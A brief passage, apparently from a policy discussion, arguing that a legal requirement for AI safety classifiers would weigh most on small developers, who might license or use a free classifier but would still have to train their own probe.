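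Rules would affect small developers most. If the law required a classifier, a company with too few requests to cover the cost of developing one would probably license a larger company's classifier or use a free one, but it would still have to train its own probe.
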